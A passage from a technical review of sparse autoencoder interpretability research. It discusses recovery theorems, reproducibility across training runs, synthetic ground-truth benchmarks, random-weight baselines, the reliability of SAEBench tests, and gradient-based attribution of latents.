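The theorem turns this into an exact test for any number of sources. Dorrell and colleagues compute an ellipse from the sources' minimum values, their covariance and the overlaps between their directions. The autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if the region spanned by the data contains this ellipse and their boundaries touch only along the axes. Overlap between directions changes the ellipse, so it can prevent a recovery that would have worked with perpendicular directions, or allow one that would have failed.

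The theorem assumes fewer sources than dimensions, which excludes superposition. It also applies to an autoencoder with energy penalties, not to the semi-NMF algorithms that Shafran and colleagues or Parekh and colleagues used. Even where it applies, we would need to know the sources and their directions to compute the ellipse, so the theorem explains when recovery works, but we can't use it to verify a decomposition of a real network.

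Zhou and Klindt find a similar boundary for the neurons of a trained classifier. Under their assumptions about the data, non-negative activations and an energy penalty lead each neuron to represent one variable if there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables. With fewer neurons than the task requires, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly. In an experiment on a task that needed eight dimensions, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one when there were fewer than eight neurons. With eight or more, both were nearly perfect. The activations of a network with too few neurons may therefore not be weighted sums of fixed directions.

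### Recovery theorems for sparse autoencoders

The theorems for SAEs allow more features than dimensions, but they need other restrictions. Cui and colleagues' proof of full recovery requires extremely rare features and non-positive interference, meaning that all feature directions are at least 90° apart. In d dimensions, at most 2d directions can satisfy this. A network with more than twice as many features as dimensions must therefore violate the assumption, and the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had millions of latents. To prove that the answer is unique, Cui and colleagues also assume that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, but nobody knows how many features a real model has.

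When features are not extremely sparse, some can disappear from the SAE's output. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features are spaced 120° apart in two dimensions and have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their optimal SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the three directions add up to zero, so values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give the same activation. But the SAE does not recover this exact decomposition either.

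Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, don't require non-positive interference. Their theorem covers n features with non-negative coefficients, under four conditions:

- Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features.
- A feature is not vanishingly weak on average where it occurs.
- The features' directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is well below 1/√n.

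The feature directions are then unique among all decompositions that meet the same conditions, up to order, scale, small errors and the splitting of a feature into several parts. This holds even if the number of features is unknown.

The limit on co-occurrence seems to matter in practice. Chen and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with 256 features, three active at a time, in 48 dimensions. The share of features it recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%.

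Real text almost certainly exceeds this limit. For a million features, 1/√n is 0.1%. A feature that is active on 1% of tokens, independently of everything else, would accompany each of the others 1% of the time, ten times that figure. "Starts with S" accompanies "short" every time. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the gap is large. Related concepts such as fear and desperation probably don't have nearly perpendicular directions either.

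Chen and colleagues also prove that one training method finds the features. It adjusts each latent's offset to control how often the latent is active, instead of penalising the coefficients. The proof covers a simplified version of the method and assumes random feature directions, whereas a trained network may arrange its features systematically.

Dorrell makes no assumptions about the features and derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have, given an L1 penalty, non-negative coefficients and parts of length one. One result is that no latent in an optimal dictionary is active only when another latent is active. If the network has separate features for the word "short" and for "starts with S", the correct dictionary breaks this rule, because the "short" latent is active only when the "starts with S" latent is. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum, and training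 would move away from it. This explains absorption more generally than the earlier proof with two perpendicular features.

Dorrell also tested whether real SAEs satisfy the conditions. They did on their training data, but increasingly failed to as the test data became less similar to it. A dictionary may therefore be the best answer for one collection of texts but not for another, even for the same network.

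### Answers that an encoder can't reach

All this concerns the best possible coefficients, which an SAE's encoder may be unable to compute. Take the dictionary e1, e2 and e3 again, and suppose we want the non-negative decomposition with the lowest L1. For an activation (x₁, x₂) with no negative entries, the correct coefficients are

z₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

z₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)

z₃ = 1.41 · min(x₁, x₂)

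For (2, 1), this gives 1, 0 and 1.41. A standard encoder can compute z₁ and z₂, because each is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum. It can't compute z₃, which depends on the smaller of the two numbers. That would require different weights depending on which number is smaller, but a single latent has the same weights for every input on which it is active. The encoder will therefore get some amounts of e3 wrong, however long we train it.

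A second pass solves the problem. In the first pass, the encoder computes z₁, z₂ and the activation's overlap with e3, which is 2.12 for (2, 1). In the second, it subtracts 0.71·(z₁ + z₂), the part of that overlap due to e1 and e2. That leaves 2.12 − 0.71 = 1.41, the right answer.

### SAEs designed to be identifiable

Nelson and colleagues propose two "identifiable SAEs". By their definition, SAEs are identifiable if two of them trained separately on unlimited data should have nearly the same parts and coefficients, up to order and sign. The first, the iSAE, changes the TopK SAE by using AbsTopK, which allows negative coefficients, and by adding a penalty on parts that nearly cancel when the data activate them together. The second, the iSAE-ME, also has an encoder with five passes, each of which corrects the result of the previous one.

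A theorem guarantees that two SAEs will nearly agree if both have small errors, satisfy the relaxed isometry condition and have sufficiently varied combinations of active latents. The agreement becomes exact only as the error goes to zero. The required variety also excludes any latent that is active only when another is. However, the theorem applies to the latents that the SAEs learned, not to the network's features. If two SAEs both absorb "starts with S" into "short", the "short" latent no longer has to be active together with the "starts with S" latent. The theorem can then guarantee that the SAEs nearly agree on latents that don't match the network's features.

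To measure agreement, Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type from different random seeds. Each SAE had 4,096 parts, of which 40 could be active at a time, and the activations had 768 dimensions. They compared dictionaries by the average cosine between matched parts, as in the archetypal SAE study but ignoring signs. They also measured the overlap between the sets of active parts by dividing the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either. Each table cell gives the cosine followed by the overlap.

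| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

On the artificial data, which came from a random dictionary of 4,096 parts, the encoder was clearly the obstacle. When Nelson and colleagues kept the AbsTopK dictionaries and replaced the encoders with a search similar to matching pursuit, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. Repeating the encoding in the iSAE-ME brought it to 0.997 and cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. (TopK had little chance here, because the true coefficients were both positive and negative and it had only one latent for each signed part.)

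The result reversed on real activations. On both networks, the iSAE-ME had the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement, so choosing an SAE by its error would have meant picking the least reproducible one. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the new encoder. Another possible explanation is that real activations may not be exact sums of 40 parts. Many approximations could then be almost equally good, and a more powerful encoder could find more of them.

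The overlap figures cast doubt on the parts found in individual activations. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 parts active in one run match active parts in the other, and about 17 do not. With AbsTopK, about nine do not match.

Higher agreement didn't make the SAEs better at isolating labelled concepts. All four types scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a benchmark that tests this for Pythia.

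### Concept Component Analysis

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from what a coefficient should mean. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the text, such as its tense or sentiment. Under certain assumptions, they show that a language model trained to predict the next token has activations of approximately the form

x ≈ A · (log-probabilities of the concepts' values, given the text so far) + b

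A coefficient is then the logarithm of a probability. If the text makes a concept 90% likely, its coefficient is −0.11, and if the concept is only 1% likely, its coefficient is −4.6. A value near zero means the concept is present. An ordinary L1 sparsity penalty pushes coefficients towards zero, so it would push every concept towards being present.

Their method, ConCA, removes the ReLU from the encoder because log-probabilities are negative, and adds a normalisation step to reduce overfitting. It uses an approximate exponential to turn the coefficients back into something like probabilities, then applies the sparsity penalty to the result.

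To test ConCA, Liu and colleagues used 27 concepts, each with pairs of texts that differ only in that concept. They trained a linear classifier for each concept and measured how well its output correlated with the coefficients found by ConCA and by SAEs. The best version of ConCA reached correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 across several models, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, since a linear classifier can produce negative values, while an SAE's ReLU sets them to zero. When they trained classifiers on a few examples from each of 113 datasets, ConCA often did better than SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

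The theorem also assumes that the text so far almost completely determines every concept, yet many sentences are ambiguous until later words settle their meaning. The proof concerns the vector from which the model computes its output, so it doesn't directly cover the middle layers. It also doesn't show that the decomposition is unique. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many solutions fit the same activations, and they rely on sparsity and earlier work on dictionary learning to choose among them. ConCA's coefficients have a clearer meaning than those of SAEs, but ConCA has the same problem with uniqueness.

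### Do repeated runs find the same parts?

Since real activations probably violate the theorems' assumptions, researchers also test uniqueness directly by training more than once and comparing the results. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different parts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) uses their matching method to study how agreement depends on the amount of data.

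Ghosh and colleagues trained four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For each latent, they looked for a counterpart in the reference twice, once by matching encoder vectors and once by matching decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both searches find the same counterpart and both cosines exceed 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

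| SAE | Training tokens | Both searches agree | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. So two SAEs can preserve predictions almost equally well even when most of their components don't match.

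Pairing two latents as counterparts is little evidence that they respond to the same thing unless their cosine similarity is high. In one pair with moderate similarity, a language model described one latent as responding to medical topics, such as cancer, and the other as responding to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely matched pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

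The study doesn't separate the effect of data from that of chance. Ghosh and colleagues compared every SAE with a single run on 500 million tokens, but didn't compare that run with a second one of the same size. At 50 million tokens, 71% of BatchTopK latents were not shared with the larger run, and we can't tell how many of these would also differ between two full-size runs. The figures may also overstate the agreement, because the runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs, the matching latents had the same position in both dictionaries, out of at least 16,000 positions, which would almost never happen by chance. Shared starting points had already inflated the agreement between archetypal SAEs.

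Some of the differences between runs follow a pattern. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and others (2026), who found that the unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction and fall into small subspaces that recur between runs. This resembles the rotation problem, in which two runs recover the same plane but different axes within it.

Two runs that agree may share a mistake. Hedging, absorption and an L0 that is too low can push every run towards the same wrong parts. Agreement shows that the data and the training method favour a part, but not that the network uses it.

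When two runs fit equally well but produce different dictionaries, we can't treat either dictionary as the only correct one. Some unmatched parts may still be real. If a network has a million features and each SAE has room for 16,000, two runs could each find real features and still have few in common. But a concept missing from one dictionary may then appear in the other, so we can't treat the active parts from a single run as a complete account of what the activation contains.

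## Are known parts recovered, and do the usual tests notice failures?

Separate training runs can agree on parts that are wrong, so a proper check requires activations whose true parts and coefficients we already know. Most types of SAE recover only some of the parts in activations that researchers have constructed for this purpose. Nobody knows the true parts of a real language model's activations, so researchers rely on indirect tests there, such as whether a latent is easy to describe. SAEs with largely random parts can do nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on some of these tests, and so can SAEs trained on activations from untrained networks.

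### Making ground truth

The usual approach is to generate the activations. A researcher picks feature directions f₁, f₂, … at random, decides for each sample which features are active and how strongly, and adds them up:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …

The SAE receives only x. The researcher then compares its parts with the directions f and its coefficients with the amounts c. Shi and colleagues note that a direct test of recovery needs both comparisons, and that success shows recovery only for data generated in the chosen way.

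Another option is to use a real network on a task whose variables we know. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) did this with chess and Othello. A network that reads only the moves of a game must keep track of the board, and we can tell from the same moves whether there is a knight on f3. Makelov and colleagues (2024) used indirect object identification, in which a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to". The answer depends on the two names, their order and which one occurs twice. The researchers used variables like these to build a labelled dictionary to compare with SAEs.

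These tasks use real activations, but they provide weaker ground truth. We know there is a knight on f3, but not which direction represents it, or whether the network has a separate feature for each piece and square. If an SAE has no latent for the knight, either the SAE failed or the network represents the board differently, an ambiguity that generated data avoid.

### Measuring recovery

The simplest way to measure recovery is to find the part with the highest cosine similarity to each true feature, then count the features for which that similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8.

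Averaging each true feature's best cosine match lets one part count for several features. Suppose the true features are French at (1, 0, 0) and French legal text at (0.71, 0.71, 0), and an SAE has learned the French direction and an unrelated part at (0, 0, 1). Both features match the French part best, with cosines of 1 and 0.71, so the average is 0.85. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each feature with a different part, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine, ignoring signs. French legal text then has to pair with the unrelated part, where its cosine is 0, so the MCC is 0.5.

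The F1 score measures whether a latent is active at the right times. Its precision is the share of the latent's active cases in which the feature is present, and its recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. Then

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is present in 100 activations and the latent is active on 80 of them and on 20 others, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

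None of these measures tests whether coefficients are the right size. A latent that has the right direction and is active at the right times gets a perfect score on all three, even if its coefficient is always half the correct value. MCC also covers only the features matched to a latent, so an SAE with 4,096 latents can score 1 on data with 16,384 features while missing three quarters of them.

### A test with 3,200 features

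Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. In one version, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about once in 300,000 activations to once in 16, because features in real models also seem to differ greatly in frequency. They trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct L0. The share of true features recovered was:

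| SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 features) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

This was barely visible in the reconstructions. With equal frequencies, the three failing types still explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four explained about 71%, although TopK found around five times as many features as the others.

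TopK succeeded with equal frequencies, so the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other types therefore failed because of how they train. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK, for example, limits only the average.

When features occurred with unequal frequencies, the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common ones. Recovering 43% of the features is therefore better than it sounds, because the most common 43% account for about 99% of all occurrences. The most common 8% account for about 55%. If TopK found roughly the most common features, it has a part for nearly everything in a typical activation, while the other types lack parts for almost half of what is there. But a rare concept may still have no part in any of the SAEs.

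Recovering the directions also doesn't guarantee the right coefficients. With 20 active features in only 100 dimensions, many inactive features overlap with the activation by chance. A rough calculation suggests that dozens of them overlap with it as strongly as a typical active feature does, so an encoder that relies on these overlaps can hardly pick out the right 20.

This crowding is unusually severe. The ratio of active latents to dimensions is 20% here, compared with 3–14% in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B (80 to 320 active latents in 2,304 dimensions). They argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because real features are correlated and theirs occur independently. Correlations would make recovery harder, but realistic data would also be less crowded, which could make it easier.

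### SynthSAEBench

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with more of the structure they expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, like the one that leads from "animal" to "dog" to "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and each parent can have only one active child at a time. Other correlations link features across the data. The test therefore includes the conditions that cause absorption and hedging.

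The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, fewer than the benchmark has features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume the same is true of SAEs for language models. They tested five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, although their reconstructions were poor. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information about whether these features were present, but the SAEs did not isolate it in single latents. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

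Matching pursuit SAEs, which replace the encoder with the search described earlier, had the opposite problem. Their reconstructions were the best, but their MCC and F1 scores were poor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then changed the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more and the other SAEs explained less of the variance. The matching pursuit SAEs explained more, even as their MCC and F1 fell. The search seems to have used accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations.

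A search can improve the coefficients when the dictionary is already correct, but training a dictionary together with a search can apparently make the dictionary worse. The same effect might explain why Nelson and colleagues' five-pass encoder had the lowest error on real activations but the lowest agreement between runs.

Which SAE does best also depends on the details of the test. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench and averaged the best cosine similarity found for each true feature. At an L0 of 20, TopK scored 0.64 and Matryoshka came last with 0.31, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best by MCC. The two studies differed in their training settings and in how they matched features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left TopK out of their main comparison. Saying that "this type of SAE recovers 40% of the features" therefore means little without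 stating the data, the settings and the matching rule.

### When the data assume the hypothesis

The researchers generated both synthetic datasets by summing fixed directions. These datasets therefore can't be used to test whether a language model's activations are also sums of fixed directions, which is the hypothesis that SAEs depend on.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso answer that their benchmark is a lower bound. SAEs are designed for sums of sparse directions, so if they fail on data that meet this assumption exactly, we can't expect them to succeed on a real model. So poor results on language models aren't necessarily caused by features that aren't directions.

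This is a good reply to anyone who blames every failure on the hypothesis, but "lower bound" is too strong. Synthetic data are easier than real activations in one respect but could be harder in others, such as the amount of overlap between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a level of overlap that they estimate corresponds to a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, the strength of the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy. If the real values are more favourable, an SAE that fails the benchmark could still work on a real model.

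Synthetic data can also test other hypotheses. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), each concept is a shape, such as a circle, a sphere or a Möbius strip, and an activation is the sum of points from a few of these shapes plus noise. TopK SAEs captured the shapes' subspaces best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Comparing how SAEs behave on real activations and on different kinds of synthetic data could eventually show which kind is most like a language model's activations.

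### Random parts on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on real activations. Since they didn't know the true features, they asked whether ordinary SAEs do better on standard tests than SAEs in which something important is random. They used three such baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every part is a random vector that never changes. The encoder learns when to use it and how much.
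- In the frozen encoder, the weights that detect each part are random. The SAE learns only the thresholds for becoming active and the parts themselves.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each part starts as a random vector and can change, but its cosine similarity to the starting vector must stay at 0.8 or above.

They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The Gemma SAEs had 73,728 latents. To measure interpretability, they tested how often GPT-4o-mini could tell from a latent's description whether the latent was active on a text, where guessing would score 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.87.

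The sparse probing test looks for the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment. The causal editing test changes the latents for a subject such as Paris and checks whether the model then gives the wrong country but still the right language. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
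|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Each baseline score comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure, which was the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for interpretability and editing. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Across all three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

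The results are still a serious problem for the tests. Interpretability scores and sparse probing depend only on the coefficients, meaning when each latent is active and how strongly, and not on the dictionary. An SAE with random parts can therefore do well at probing if its encoder has learned something useful. Even the frozen encoder beat the 0.50 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues think this is partly because, with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

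Causal editing does depend on the parts, and at layer 12 it clearly separated the frozen decoder from the fully trained SAE. It was much less informative on the Llama layer, where the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.53 and the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. One frozen JumpReLU SAE there explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing. The editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. The baselines came close to the trained SAEs on this layer because neither group did much better than an edit that does nothing.

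Equal scores don't show that ordinary SAEs learn only random parts either, because two SAEs can get the same score with very different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training the same baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing the results for each test separately.

### Does a soft-frozen decoder still learn?

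The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline and also the least random. Suppose a part starts as a random vector r, and the network has a feature f perpendicular to it. During training, the part can become

0.8r + 0.6f

This vector has length one and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its starting vector, so it satisfies the rule. But its cosine with the feature is now 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, even the closest of 73,728 random vectors would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given feature.

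Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any part could turn far enough to match a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must get its results by combining nearly fixed random directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but not a partial one like the vector above.

Their own experiments suggest that partial learning matters a great deal. They varied how close the parts had to stay to their starting vectors, again at layer 12. Together with the frozen and fully trained SAEs from the same type of random start, the results were:

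| Minimum cosine with the starting vector | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

When a part must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its starting vector, its cosine with a feature perpendicular to that vector can reach only 0.31. Yet allowing this small change closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and fully trained parts, and about 75% of the gap in causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder therefore seems to do well because of what it learns, so it is a poor example of a random dictionary.

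A decomposition can be inaccurate with little loss in its interpretability score. When each part had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a direction chosen at random before training, at least 64% of its squared length lay along that direction, yet the interpretability score fell by only 0.03. A part's description can be accurate about when the part is active even if most of what the part adds to the reconstruction is unrelated to that description.

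Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because ordinary SAEs also seemed to learn little. After 5% of its training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its parts remained close to their random starting vectors. They suggest that training may mostly make small adjustments to random parts, though they don't claim to have confirmed this.

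*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* offers another explanation, that reconstruction improves long before the parts settle. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20, when SAEs from different random starts agreed no more than random dictionaries would. For TopK SAEs, agreement then rose for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average best cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level. On one layer of Pythia-410M, agreement reached more than four times the random level after enough training. Parts that stay near their starting vectors early in training may therefore move later, and stopping training when the error levels off may leave an SAE unfinished.

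### Which benchmarks track the truth?

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes tests of interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of its tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, five types at seven L0 values each, and built synthetic versions of three of the tests to check whether SAEs with better scores had also recovered the true features better.

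For comparison, he added a perfect SAE, or oracle, which contained the 4,096 most common features and returned their exact amounts. He also made three deliberately bad SAEs. Two had random weights, and the third had its parts shuffled among the latents. Sparse probing doesn't use the parts, so shuffling them can't change its score.

The two tests compared with sparse probing both involve removing latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) measures how much this reduces a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measures whether removing the latents for one class harms that class's classifier more than it harms the other classifiers.

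The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' MCC. The last column uses only features too rare for the SAEs to have learned, so a good test should show no correlation there.

| Test | Latents used or removed | Features the SAE should have | Features it should lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
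| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | Not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | Not tested |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth reasonably well, but TPP scores with the usual 10 latents didn't track it at all. SCR looks acceptable with 10 latents, but the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. On variations of the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

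Results on Gemma-2-2B also count against SCR and TPP. Chanin tested SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would mean that the SAEs were getting worse. SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs when the test removed only 10. He recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

This makes some earlier results look less important. One is AbsTopK's advantage over the other SAEs at every layer on two benchmarks, the only ones where it had such an advantage, which measure the same things as SCR and TPP. Another is the failure of the more balanced version of Matryoshka SAEs to improve on a test of removing spurious concepts.

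The most reliable test was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used tasks from the same source to support their claim that many SAEs have too low an L0, so that evidence is more reliable. But sparse probing also has limits. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE in the synthetic test detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

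Small differences in any of these scores may be noise. Chanin ran each test five times on the same public SAE and calculated how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable. The threshold was 0.035 for the standard version of sparse probing with one latent, slightly more than the 0.03 gap between Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained and frozen SAEs. Their own threshold would be lower because they averaged over three runs. For sae-probes with one latent, Chanin's threshold was only 0.004.

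Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. Only seven of 34 measurements reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, including one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each random start. Researchers who compare similar SAEs using a single run of each may therefore choose one because of its random start.

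In the audit, Chanin couldn't compare interpretability scores or causal editing with the ground truth, because both need real text or a real model. The tests he could check rely on a generator he helped design, so sparse probing may track the ground truth less well for a real network.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, while others had random ones. As a control, they also used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

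They tested descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, much as Korznikov and colleagues did. Scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. The gap was narrower in larger models. Explained variance was also often similar.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still preserves information about its input. If "Monday" always has the same starting vector, it will produce related activations in later layers, and an SAE can learn a latent for it. That latent is easy to label "Monday", and the label is correct. In the control, a word no longer has the same starting vector each time, which explains why the control's scores are so low.

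A short calculation shows how a sparse structure can survive random weights. If the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The output is a sparse sum with the same coefficients and a new dictionary, WD. The nonlinear steps in a real network complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found signs in experiments with small random networks that those steps can make activations look even sparser. They did not establish how much each effect contributes to the results for Pythia.

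The latents did differ in a way that the interpretability score didn't measure. In the trained model, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In the random networks, latents in later layers still mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. Heap and colleagues show that a high average score can come from latents that only recognise specific tokens, so a report that 90% of latents have good descriptions is weak evidence that the SAE has found anything the network learned. Given the difference in later layers, they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

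Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite this result and suggest that trained and random networks are harder to tell apart in language because words are already sparse and meaningful before the network processes them. In chess, a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the positions of several pieces, so a latent that recognises a single move can't detect it.

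## Do interventions confirm the attributions?

A part can have an accurate label and a correct coefficient even if the network doesn't use it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers estimate how much the part contributes to the output, then change the activation and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### From coefficients to outputs

Let y be the output of interest, such as the logit for one possible next word. The gradient g lists how fast y changes as each entry of the activation grows, so g · d is the change in y per unit of a part d. If the part has coefficient z, removing it should lower y by about

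attribution = z (g · d)

This first-order estimate treats the rest of the network as if it were linear. It is faster than ablation because one backward pass gives g, and with it the attribution of every part, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

Suppose the output is y = 3x₁ + x₂ and the activation is (1, 1), so y is 4 and g is (3, 1). Three of the earlier decompositions give these attributions:

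| Decomposition of (1, 1) | e1 | e2 | e3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 + e2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.41·e3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2·e1 + 2·e2 − 1.41·e3 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |

Ablation confirms every number in the table. In the last row, for example, removing the negative amount of e3 moves the activation to (2, 2) and raises the output from 4 to 8, as predicted by the attribution of −4. Such a match confirms the predicted effect of that removal, but researchers can't tell from it which of the three decompositions the network uses.

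Some attributions don't use the decomposition's coefficients at all. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compute

attribution = −(g · d)((x − x̄) · d)

Here g is the gradient of the model's loss on a particular completion, and x̄ is the average activation over many prompts. The formula estimates how much the loss would rise if the activation's projection onto d were set to its average value, a procedure called mean ablation. It doesn't use the autoencoder's encoder, so a latent can have a nonzero attribution even when its coefficient is zero. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), which is pure e1, the average activation is zero, and the output is x₁. The projection onto e3 and the gradient along e3 are both 0.71, so e3 gets an attribution of 0.5 even though a joint fit gives it a coefficient of zero.

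### Redundant parts

The first-order estimate fails if the gradient changes between the current activation and the ablated one. Suppose

y = min(z₁ + z₂, 1)

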